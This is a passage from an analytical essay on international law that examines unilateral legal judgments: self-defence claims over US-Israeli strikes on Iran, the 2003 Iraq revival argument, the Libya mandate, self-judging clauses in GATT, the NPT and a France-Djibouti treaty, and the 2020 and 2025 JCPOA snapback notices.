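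Both sides also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Danon and Sa'ar relied on its Board of Governors, which had found on 12 June that Iran was not complying with its inspection duties. Iravani left out that finding and relied on the Director General's latest report, which he read as showing no diversion of nuclear material and no weapons programme. The Board's finding was a central determination, but of a different trigger from the one for self-defence. Under the IAEA's statute, non-compliance leads to a report to the Security Council and does not entitle any state to bomb the sites.

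The Council has judged such a strike before. In 1981 it unanimously condemned Israel's destruction of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who once helped to draft American letters under Article 51, reports that the United States voted for the condemnation and took the view that a state's military capacity to injure or destroy another was not enough to justify force in self-defence.

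The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, hitting about twenty cities on the first day, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Iran's delegate told the Security Council that day that the attack met none of the criteria for self-defence. Colombia's delegate warned against "selective interpretations", and Russia's delegate recalled the claims the United States made in 2003 about Iraqi weapons.

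The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, set out the legal case ten days after the war began, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He called the campaign the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. He also wrote that any judgement of the threat's imminence must account for decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Just Security objects that the 2025 fighting had ended in a ceasefire, so the United States needed a new justification for a new attack. The existence of a war does not make starting it lawful, as Russia's war in Ukraine shows, and past attacks do not add up to a permanent right of self-defence. This objection seems right, because a government that can count every hostile act since 1979 towards an imminent threat will almost always find one.

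Iran replied with attacks on American bases in neighbouring states, and it too invoked Article 51. Its delegate promised on 28 February to spare the neighbours' own interests, but Bahrain complained the same day that Iran had attacked it without any justification. Article 51 leaves the Council free to make its own determination at any time, and on 11 March it found that Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states breached international law and seriously threatened international peace. The vote was thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reported that a Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received only four votes. The Council could rule on Iran's conduct because neither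 China nor Russia used its veto, whereas the United States could have vetoed any similar ruling on its own conduct.

A ceasefire in April ended the main campaign, but both sides kept shooting and calling it self-defence. Iran struck Israel on 7 June and justified the strike in a letter citing Israeli violations of the ceasefire. In the letter, Iravani also argued that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot later rely on Article 51, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects Israeli allegations at UN, reaffirms right to self-defense* (2026). ANI's *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026) reported that days later Iran cited Article 51 for strikes on American bases, which it described as retaliation for American strikes on southern Iran.

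On 17 November Iran fired drones at an American radar installation in Bahrain, and an American jet attacked a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, according to WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026). An American official again cited self-defence. The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) adds that the United States had carried out a series of limited, unannounced strikes since early September. Those strikes are hard to reconcile with the duty to report immediately, unless the March letter covers every later strike. Each government can point to an earlier attack by the other, so which one is acting in self-defence depends largely on the date from which the events are counted.

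### Iraq and the revival argument

Waltz claimed self-defence in 2026, but in 2003 the American and British governments rested their case for invading Iraq mainly on a Security Council authorisation that was more than twelve years old. Lawyers call their case the revival argument. It has five premises:

1. In Resolution 678 (1990), the Council authorised force against Iraq.
2. In Resolution 687 (1991), the Council suspended that authority without ending it.
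3. A material breach of the ceasefire terms revives the authority.
4. In Resolution 1441 (2002), the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply.
5. If Iraq missed the opportunity, states could use force without a new Council decision.

The argument fails if any one of these is false.

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 678. It authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce its demand for withdrawal and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace in the area. In *Effect of a Recent United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2002), John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the American president, set out the American position that this covered the disarmament orders the Council issued after the war. Critics answered that the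 Council meant the resolutions it had already adopted by November 1990, and that the purpose was to free Kuwait. The Council did recall the authorisation in broad terms in Resolution 1441, which supports Yoo's reading. But it wrote that Resolution 678 "authorized" force, and Yoo had to explain in a footnote why the past tense did not mean that the authority had expired.

After Iraq's defeat, the Council declared a ceasefire in Resolution 687 and ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Yoo compared the ceasefire to an armistice, which interrupts a war but leaves both sides able to resume it. He added that the Council either ends an authorisation expressly or sets a time limit, such as the two months it gave the 1994 mission to Rwanda, and that it had done neither for the authorisation against Iraq.

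The objection is that the ceasefire was the Council's own decision, and that in the last paragraph of Resolution 687 the Council decided "to take such further steps as may be required". That suggests that the Council, not the former belligerents, was to decide the next step. Yoo's rule also extends too far. By his own list, the Council had never terminated its 1950 recommendation that states help South Korea repel an attack, so on his reasoning that authority would still have been available in 2002.

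The United States and Britain disagreed about the effect of a breach. Yoo held that the United States could find a material breach on its own and suspend the ceasefire, much as a party may suspend a treaty. Peter Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, thought that only the Council could make that finding, and that the breach had to be serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, part of the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot, sets out his reasoning.

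Past practice gave Goldsmith some support. In January 1993 the Council's president declared Iraq in material breach and warned of serious consequences. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq days later, and the UN Secretary-General said they had a mandate under Resolution 678. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq again in December 1998, after the Council had condemned a "flagrant violation" without authorising force. This time, Russia and China protested that the two countries had no such mandate.

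Opponents rejected the comparison with treaties. The American lawyers Jules Lobel and Michael Ratner had argued in 1999 that only the Council could find Iraq in material breach. Kirgis (2002), in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, showed that the comparison was awkward even if one accepted it. The United States would have to show either that Iraq's breach specially affected it, though the resolutions mainly protected Iraq's neighbours, or that the breach had radically changed the position of every party.

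On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, in which it decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach". In the next paragraph it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply", with stronger inspections. Yoo thought the finding alone restored the authority to use force. Goldsmith again disagreed, arguing that the Council would hardly have offered a last chance if states could attack the same day. He told the Iraq Inquiry that members of the Council remembered 1998 and wanted a "firebreak" between the finding and any war. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers". France, Russia and China jointly declared that it excluded any automatic use of force.

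The last premise was the most disputed. Under paragraph 4 of the resolution, false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration and failure to cooperate would be a "further material breach", which would be reported to the Council "for assessment". Under paragraph 12, the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The American and British governments argued that the Council had already decided what would count as a breach, and had promised only to discuss any breach, not to vote on it. Negroponte said openly that if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions.

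France, Russia and China answered that it would be up to the Council to take a position on the inspectors' report. The Council had no clear reason to ask for an assessment if nothing depended on it. Kirgis found a further hint in a change of wording. The American draft had the Council meeting "to restore" international peace, the verb used in Resolution 678, but the final text had "to secure", which could mean that members no longer saw the situation as that of 1990. Tom Bingham, a former senior law lord in Britain, later argued that the Council must have meant to make such a decision collectively.

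American negotiators had refused any wording that required a second Security Council decision, and the French knew it. Goldsmith relied on this history but conceded that he had little hard evidence that France had accepted that only a discussion was required.

The wording alone does not settle the question because, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the drafters deliberately left ambiguous how serious a failure had to be, who would determine that it had happened and whether there would be a second resolution. Each government could vote for the text because each could read its own position into it. The Council voted unanimously in November, but by March its members had still not agreed on who would decide. In my view, opponents of the war still have the stronger argument, because a claimed exception to the ban on force needs a clear grant of authority, which an ambiguous text does not provide.

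### Who found Iraq in breach

In the United States, Yoo wrote in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) that the President could determine whether Iraq had committed a material breach. His office had not yet seen the declaration, which was due the next day. He read the word "and" in paragraph 4 as "or", so that a false declaration would be enough for a breach even if Iraq cooperated with the inspectors in every other way. Yoo also held out self-defence as an alternative basis for using force, and again left the President to judge whether the threat was imminent.

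The British government took longer to reach its finding. In January 2003 Goldsmith gave the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, draft advice that force would need a further Council decision. He then spoke to the British ambassador at the UN and to American government lawyers, and moved towards their view. In his formal advice of 7 March he wrote that a second resolution was the safest legal course, but that a "reasonable case" could be made that force would be lawful without one. He warned that a court might well disagree, and that the government would need strong evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate.

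The inspectors were not providing that evidence. On the same day, their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq was destroying banned missiles and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. France argued that inspections were working and that the final opportunity had not ended.

The head of the British armed forces wanted a plain answer on whether the war was lawful. By 13 March Goldsmith had decided that the better view was that it was lawful without a second resolution, provided Iraq had committed further material breaches. On 14 March his office asked Blair's to confirm that it was "unequivocally" the Prime Minister's view that Iraq had done so, and Blair's private secretary confirmed it the next day. Goldsmith's conclusion therefore rested on a factual judgment made by Blair, who wanted to join the war.

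Chilcot's inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on. It took no position on whether the war was legal, but called the way the government had decided it had a legal basis "far from satisfactory". On 17 March, the United States, Britain and Spain, who lacked the votes for a second resolution, stopped seeking one. The invasion began three days later.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the American and British governments sent to look for the weapons, published its main report in 2004. It found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. The two governments' assessment of the danger, which had persuaded many people to support the war, was a false positive.

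They may have been partly right about the wording of paragraph 4. David Kay, the group's first leader, reported that Iraq had hidden equipment and research from the inspectors, and he told the US Senate that it had violated Resolution 1441. A country without a stockpile could still break its duty to disclose everything. This is a weakness of a trigger based on reporting duties, because an actor can find it met without showing that the underlying danger exists.

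### Libya and the end of an authorisation

The dispute over Libya began after the Council had clearly authorised force. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on rebel-held Benghazi. In Resolution 1973 the Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. American, British and French forces began bombing two days later, and NATO soon took command.

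The British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that if the coalition's purpose was to save Benghazi, it had achieved this in less than 24 hours. NATO went on bombing for seven months. In April 2011, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue as long as he was in power to protect civilians. The African Union proposed a ceasefire, which Gaddafi accepted, but the rebels refused it because it did not require him to leave.

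The three leaders had a reasonable point, since a ruler who has threatened a city may attack it again after the aircraft leave. But on their reading, civilians would be safe only once the government had fallen, so the mandate to protect them in practice meant helping one side win. Russia, China, South Africa and others accused NATO of exceeding its authority. Russia cited Libya that October when it and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, though both had other reasons to protect the Syrian government.

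Resolution 1973 on Libya contained no end date and named nobody to decide when civilians were safe. The states doing the bombing therefore decided this themselves, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto any resolution to stop them. The Council ended the authorisation only on 31 October 2011, eleven days after rebels killed Gaddafi. It could have kept the decision for itself, as it did for Haiti in 1994, when it provided that the multinational force would leave once the Council determined that the country was secure and stable.

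Brazil, which had abstained, responded in November 2011 with a paper on "responsibility while protecting". The phrase adapts the name of the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Brazil proposed that states exhaust peaceful means first, that the Council limit the legal scope, operations and duration of each authorisation, and that force never cause more harm than it was authorised to prevent. It also called for better procedures to monitor how states interpret and carry out the Council's resolutions.

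Western governments objected that a strict order of steps could delay help until too late, and that close monitoring would let opponents of an operation interfere in how commanders ran it. Brazil softened the demand that peaceful means be tried before force, and the Council never adopted the proposal. Monitoring would have made it easier to see when NATO's aims had changed, but would not have removed the three vetoes. A time limit would have constrained the intervening states more, because they would have needed nine votes, and no veto from Russia or China, to continue.

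## Treaty clauses that name one state as the judge

Under the own-risk rule, a state may act on its own view of the facts, but a court can later find that the view was wrong. Some treaties remove part of this risk by writing the state's opinion into the rule. Compare two versions of a trade rule:

- A state may ban imports if the ban is necessary for its security.
- A state may ban imports if it considers the ban necessary for its security.

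The second version is a self-judging clause, because the state's own opinion is part of the legal test. A court applying it can ask little more than whether the government honestly thought the ban was necessary, which is much harder to disprove than the necessity a court would examine under the first version.

Other clauses let one state judge another. In 2025 three European governments used such a clause to bring back UN sanctions on Iran by declaring that Iran was breaking a nuclear deal. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned.

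### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

The most disputed self-judging clause is in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of WTO law. Under Article XXI, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

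In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice (1986) pointed out the importance of the word "considers". The 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua also had a security exception, but it covered only measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. The court noted that, unlike GATT, the treaty did not refer to measures "considered by a party to be such". The judges could therefore decide for themselves whether the exception applied. They set out to determine whether the risk to American security was reasonable and whether the measures were "not merely useful but 'necessary'".

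One of those measures was the trade embargo that President Ronald Reagan imposed on Nicaragua in May 1985. SUNS (1986), a trade news bulletin, reported that the ICJ found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential American interests, and so could not find the embargo necessary.

Nicaragua also complained about the embargo under GATT. According to the panel's report, the United States agreed to a panel only on the understanding that the panel could not "examine or judge the validity of or motivation for" the American use of Article XXI. The panel therefore could not say whether the embargo was lawful, but it did ask how GATT's members could prevent abuse of the exception if only the state using it could interpret it.

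The two proceedings concerned the same embargo in the same year, but their different outcomes do not prove that "considers" puts a measure beyond review. GATT members then set up panels by consensus, so the United States could bargain over what the panel was allowed to examine.

### What a panel may check

No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019, when one ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia was blocking its exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016, Russia required Ukrainian goods bound for those countries to go through Belarus instead of crossing the Russian-Ukrainian border, with special seals and registration cards. From July, it banned the transit of many of these goods unless Russia granted an exception at the request of Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision.

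The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) considers three readings of the words "which it considers". The narrowest would let the state decide only whether its measure was necessary. The second would also let it decide which security interests were essential, and the widest would add whether there was a war or emergency. The panel rejected the widest reading because a member's duties would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

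The drafting history partly supports each side. The first American draft of 1946, for a planned trade organisation, would have let some disputes over the security exceptions go to the ICJ, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that nobody may review. A February 1947 draft subjected the security exceptions to a ban on disguised protectionism and did not contain the words "it considers". Negotiators added those words later that year and left that ban out of Article XXI, so they meant to give governments more freedom.

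The panel divided the decision as follows:

| Question | Who decides | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | Armed conflict, open or latent, or a crisis or general instability in or around a state |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | The dates |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith | A description of them, which must be more specific the further the emergency is from armed conflict |
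| Could the measure protect those interests? | The panel | A link that is not implausible |
| Was the measure necessary? | The state | Nothing more |

This test requires a state to act in good faith both when it names its security interest and when it chooses its measure. The state may not relabel an ordinary trade interest, such as protecting its farmers, as an essential security interest. Its measure must also have a believable connection to the interest the state names, and it fails if it is "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that the state cannot plausibly have taken it for security reasons.

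Russia met the test easily. It described the emergency mostly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border, refugees and foreign sanctions, and said that it could not disclose more. The panel complained of the description's "allusiveness" but found it "minimally satisfactory", because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. The measures concerned goods crossing the border between the two countries, so their connection to the emergency was plausible. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

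The panel was arguably lenient toward Russia. Russia had helped to create the emergency by annexing Crimea in 2014, but the panel held that it did not matter who was responsible. On that reading of Article XXI, a government that starts a war can use the war to escape its trade duties. The general defence of necessity is stricter, since a state that contributed to a danger cannot rely on it.

The other reason is Russia's motive. The restrictions of January 2016 began on the day a trade agreement between Ukraine and the European Union took effect, and Ukraine called them a punishment for choosing Europe. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, finds "obvious economic motivations" that cast doubt on Russia's good faith. The panel replied in effect that the political and economic motives could not be separated, because the dispute over Europe had led to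 the conflict. It was probably right about the history, but a plausibility test will seldom detect a commercial motive when the government also has a real conflict with the same neighbour.

Some measures can still fail the test. Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing matches that belonged to the Qatari company beIN. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could serve Saudi Arabia's security, since the aim was to end all contact with Qataris. But it found no connection between the crisis and the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute beoutQ, a failure that had also harmed rights holders outside Qatar.

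### The American position

The United States took part in Russia's case to defend the widest reading. In a submission quoted by *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, it told the panel that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible for review". On this view, "which it considers" governs everything that follows it, including whether there is an emergency. Davies, who co-wrote that article, argues that neither the text nor the context of the clause supports this. The main difficulty for the American view is the list of three groups, which would hardly limit anything if each state could apply it as it liked.

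The better American argument is the practical one that governments are unlikely to let three trade experts decide whether their country is in danger, and may ignore the WTO if it insists on deciding.

In March 2018 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, after his Commerce Department concluded that imports were weakening industries the country needed for its security. The Defense Secretary, James Mattis, agreed that unfairly traded imports were a threat, but wrote that the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal.

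China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained about the tariffs, and on 9 December 2022 WTO panels ruled for all four. The United States had cited worldwide excess steelmaking capacity as an emergency in international relations. The panels held that such an emergency requires critical or serious tensions and that the excess capacity did not qualify, so they did not need to decide whether the tariffs were necessary or whether the United States had acted in good faith.

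Twelve days later another panel ruled against an American requirement, adopted after China's crackdown in Hong Kong, that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The panel took the concerns about human rights seriously but found that relations had not broken down far enough to be an emergency, partly because the United States still cooperated with Hong Kong in other areas.

The US Trade Representative's office replied that WTO panels had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions, and that the tariffs would stay. In January 2023 the United States appealed all five reports to the defunct Appellate Body, so none has taken effect. In 2025 India argued that the renewed steel tariffs were really temporary protection for an industry, which would have entitled India to retaliate. The United States again cited Article XXI. It raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries that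 June.

So far, panels have been reasonably consistent in accepting a government's Article XXI defense when there was a real break between states and rejecting it otherwise, but their view has not changed American policy. As long as a losing government can block a ruling by appealing, Article XXI works for the United States almost as though the widest reading were correct.

### Good faith outside trade

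The ICJ reviewed a self-judging clause in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France. Bernard Borrel, a French judge advising Djibouti's government, had died there in 1995, and French investigators were still examining his death. Djibouti asked France for the investigation file in 2004, and France refused. A 1986 treaty required the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but allowed a state to refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

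France argued that such a decision was its own to make. The ICJ agreed that the clause gave France very considerable discretion but held that France still had to use it in good faith. The court then checked whether the competent French authority had made the decision and whether its reasons were among those the treaty allowed. The investigating judge had written that documents from the intelligence services appeared throughout the file, so France could not safely hand over even part of it. The ICJ accepted this reason without examining whether releasing the file would actually have harmed France.

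Djibouti won on a different point. The treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and France had not passed on the judge's reasons to Djibouti. The ICJ found a breach, but treated its finding as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to release the file.

A duty to give reasons makes a good-faith test easier to apply. The French judge had written down her reasons at the time, before anybody sued. Russia described its security interests to the WTO panel only after Ukraine had complained, when its lawyers knew what they had to prove. A government that must give its reasons when it acts can still invent them, but it cannot adapt them to a complaint that has not yet been made.

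### Withdrawing in the supreme interest

Arms control treaties often let a state judge for itself when it may leave. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ..." its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say which events it means.

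In Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the words "it decides" come before every other part of the test. Under GATT, a lawyer could argue that the existence of an emergency is an objective question and that the state judges only what is necessary. That argument is harder to make under Article X, where the state also decides whether the events are extraordinary and related to the treaty. The state must give its reasons, which allows others to criticise a bad decision, and three months' notice, which gives the Security Council time to respond, but neither requirement gives anyone the power to refuse the withdrawal.

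North Korea is the only country that has tried to leave the NPT. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to see two further sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. The "extraordinary events" it cited were a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's request to see the sites, which it said showed bias. The exercise had taken place in most years since 1976, and the request was part of the inspection system that North Korea had accepted.

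Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the official copies of the treaty, questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

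In January 2003, during a new dispute about its nuclear programme, North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice. It claimed it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, so it would leave the treaty the next day. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice or resuming one ten years later, and many members thought North Korea had to give a fresh three months' notice. Even on that view, North Korea was out of the treaty by April 2003 unless its reasons for leaving were too weak to count, and nobody had the authority to decide whether they were.

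NPT members have never agreed whether North Korea has left the treaty. At their conferences, the chair has held North Korea's nameplate so that nobody has to display or remove it. The Security Council discussed the matter in April 2003 but took no action. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council imposed sanctions and first demanded that the country retract its withdrawal announcement, which it has not done.

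A stricter clause might not have stopped North Korea, which was breaking the inspection rules while it was still a member. But it could have made the legal position clear in 2003 and brought the Security Council in earlier. In 2009 the Council promised to address any future notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. The Council can do little more without a change to the treaty.

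Few powerful states would want the clause changed. In 2002 the United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have signed the treaty in 1972 if leaving it had required another body's agreement.

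### Snapback

Each of these clauses lets a state judge its own needs, whereas the nuclear deal with Iran let a state judge another's conduct. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the JCPOA in Resolution 2231, which also set out how the sanctions would return if Iran broke the deal.

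Normally, Russia or China could have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Resolution 2231 reverses the vote. This is called snapback, the automatic return of lifted sanctions after one party gives notice of non-performance. The text of the resolution, which the United Nations published with the record of the meeting, sets out the procedure. Suppose that Germany, which is not a permanent member, wants the sanctions back:

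1. Germany notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. If no member of the Council has submitted a draft resolution within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. The draft has to propose that the relief from sanctions continue.
3. The Council must vote on the draft within thirty days of Germany's notice.
4. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

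Russia and China can vote to continue sanctions relief for Iran, but the draft also needs seven other votes and no veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States. If Russia or China vetoed the draft, the sanctions would return. A veto normally protects an accused state and its allies, but here it helps the accusing side by ending the relief.

Germany would not have to prove its claim, and the resolution does not require a finding by the IAEA, although IAEA reports are the obvious evidence. The Council only "expresses its intention" to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. If Germany later thinks that Iran has fixed the problem, it can stop the process by telling the Council so within the thirty days, but Iran's own claim that it has complied would not stop it.

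A state that sends a notice under Resolution 2231 makes a delegated decision that can impose duties on every member of the UN, because the returning sanctions bind them all. A government that claims self-defence, by contrast, decides only what it may do itself. A state still has reason to be cautious about sending a notice, because the resolution records Iran's warning that it would stop performing the deal if the sanctions returned. The notifying state therefore risks losing the limits on Iran's programme that it wants to enforce.

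### The American attempt of 2020

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA and began to restore American sanctions. Two years later his government wanted to keep the UN's arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire in October 2020. On 14 August 2020 the Security Council voted on an American draft resolution to extend it, and only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour. Six days later, the United States gave notice that Iran was not carrying out its commitments under the deal.

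Governments disputed whether the United States could give notice at all, because Resolution 2231 reserves that power for a "JCPOA participant State" and the United States had left the JCPOA. Few disputed that Iran had exceeded the limits on enriching uranium.

In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, the American ambassador, Kelly Craft (2020), set out her government's case. Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the "JCPOA participants" by name, including the United States. Craft argued that the Council could have limited the right to states "currently" participating but had not. It had evidently thought about who should have the power, she argued, because it had added the word "State" in the next paragraph, which excludes the European Union. In her view, only the Council could change its own definition. She compared the list to one in a resolution on Mali, which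 names three groups as "the Malian parties". No government could shorten that list by announcing that one of the groups no longer counted, she argued.

Opponents also argued that a state cannot claim a right under an arrangement whose duties it has abandoned. Craft answered that the JCPOA was a political arrangement, not a binding treaty, so the United States broke no legal duty by leaving it and kept its rights under the resolution.

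Craft's reading of paragraph 10 is stronger than most governments admitted. Its weakness is that it would let a state that had quit the deal end it for everybody who stayed. The resolution gives participants this power to protect a bargain they are keeping, and it is hard to believe that China, Russia or Iran would have agreed to give the same power to a state that had stopped keeping it.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected. Indonesia held the presidency in August and Niger in September, and neither put a draft resolution to a vote. If the American notice was valid, the sanctions would return without one. The United States announced on 19 September that the sanctions were back in force, but almost no other government treated them that way. In December, the foreign ministers of the remaining participants called Resolution 2231 "fully in force", according to a United Nations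 report. The United States withdrew its notice in February 2021, under President Joe Biden.

Resolution 2231 did not say who would decide whether a notifying state was a participant. The drafters had removed the vote on whether Iran was at fault, but other governments could still deny that the notifying state was a participant.

### The European notice of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the JCPOA, gave notice on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in significant non-performance. They could not wait much longer, because the power to restore sanctions would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The holder of a power that lapses on a fixed date has a reason to use it before then, even if talks might succeed a month later. The Europeans had offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with their concerns about its enriched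 uranium and returned to serious talks, but they judged that Iran had not done so.

South Korea, then president of the Security Council, tabled the draft to continue the sanctions relief, and the Council rejected it on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.

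France's delegate told the Council that Iran had exceeded all the limits in the deal and restricted inspections. Iran's delegate denied any breach. China's delegate gave a different defence, saying that American sanctions had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. This fairly describes how the deal fell apart, since Iran began to exceed the limits a year after the United States left. But the trigger in Resolution 2231 is significant non-performance, regardless of who caused it.

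China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and the resolution until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 26 September the Council rejected this too, again by four votes to nine with the same two abstentions. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at midnight GMT the following night.

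Opponents also objected to the procedure. Under the JCPOA's dispute process, a joint commission, foreign ministers and possibly an advisory board try to resolve a complaint. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), opponents argued that the Europeans had bypassed this process, which allows 35 days for a solution, and that a participant may go to the Council only if that process fails. The Europeans relied on a complaint they had filed under the process in January 2020, which had never been resolved.

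The text of Resolution 2231 supports the Europeans. The Council "decides" that it will vote after a notice, but only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. The deal puts dispute settlement first, so the objection would be serious if the Europeans had never used it. They had made a complaint in 2020, although Iran can fairly answer that this was a poor substitute for a new attempt five years later.

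Iran and Russia also used the 2020 argument against the Europeans. Russia called them "chronic violators" of the deal. The Europeans had failed to make up for the American sanctions, and in October 2023 they kept sanctions they had promised to lift. If a state that breaks its own commitments cannot accuse another, their notice was as invalid as the American one. That argument goes too far, because hardly any participant had fully complied after 2018, so almost none could have used the power. The Europeans had broken some promises but, unlike the United States, had not left the deal.

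The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Security Council on 26 September that the notice was "legally void, politically reckless and procedurally flawed". Russia's delegate said there "has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

The clearest difference between the two attempts is that most Council members rejected the American notice in 2020 and most accepted the European one. Resolution 2231 does not require a majority to accept a notice, but majority support made it possible for the president to table the draft and for the UN to treat the old resolutions as restored.

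The European Union restored its own sanctions on 29 September 2025. On 18 October, China, Iran and Russia jointly declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue was over. The two sides still hold these positions at the end of 2026.

Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but they can make them harder to enforce. Under Resolution 2231, sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to continue relief. That rule applies only to the vote on relief, so Russia and China could still veto the extension of the monitoring experts' mandate in September 2026. The restored resolutions also ban most arms sales to Iran. Russia and China are the suppliers Iran is most likely to turn to, and they do not accept that the ban is in force.

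## How errors multiply when several actors decide alone

Under snapback, France alone could have brought back the UN sanctions on Iran, even if every other government thought Iran was complying. Such a rule lets whichever state is most convinced that the trigger has been met decide. Even if every state is honest and usually right, the group will act wrongly more often than any one member would. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

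"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead because it expects more good than harm, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree for everybody. A real case may be that of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction. He assumed that others had noticed too, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

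### Any one, most or all

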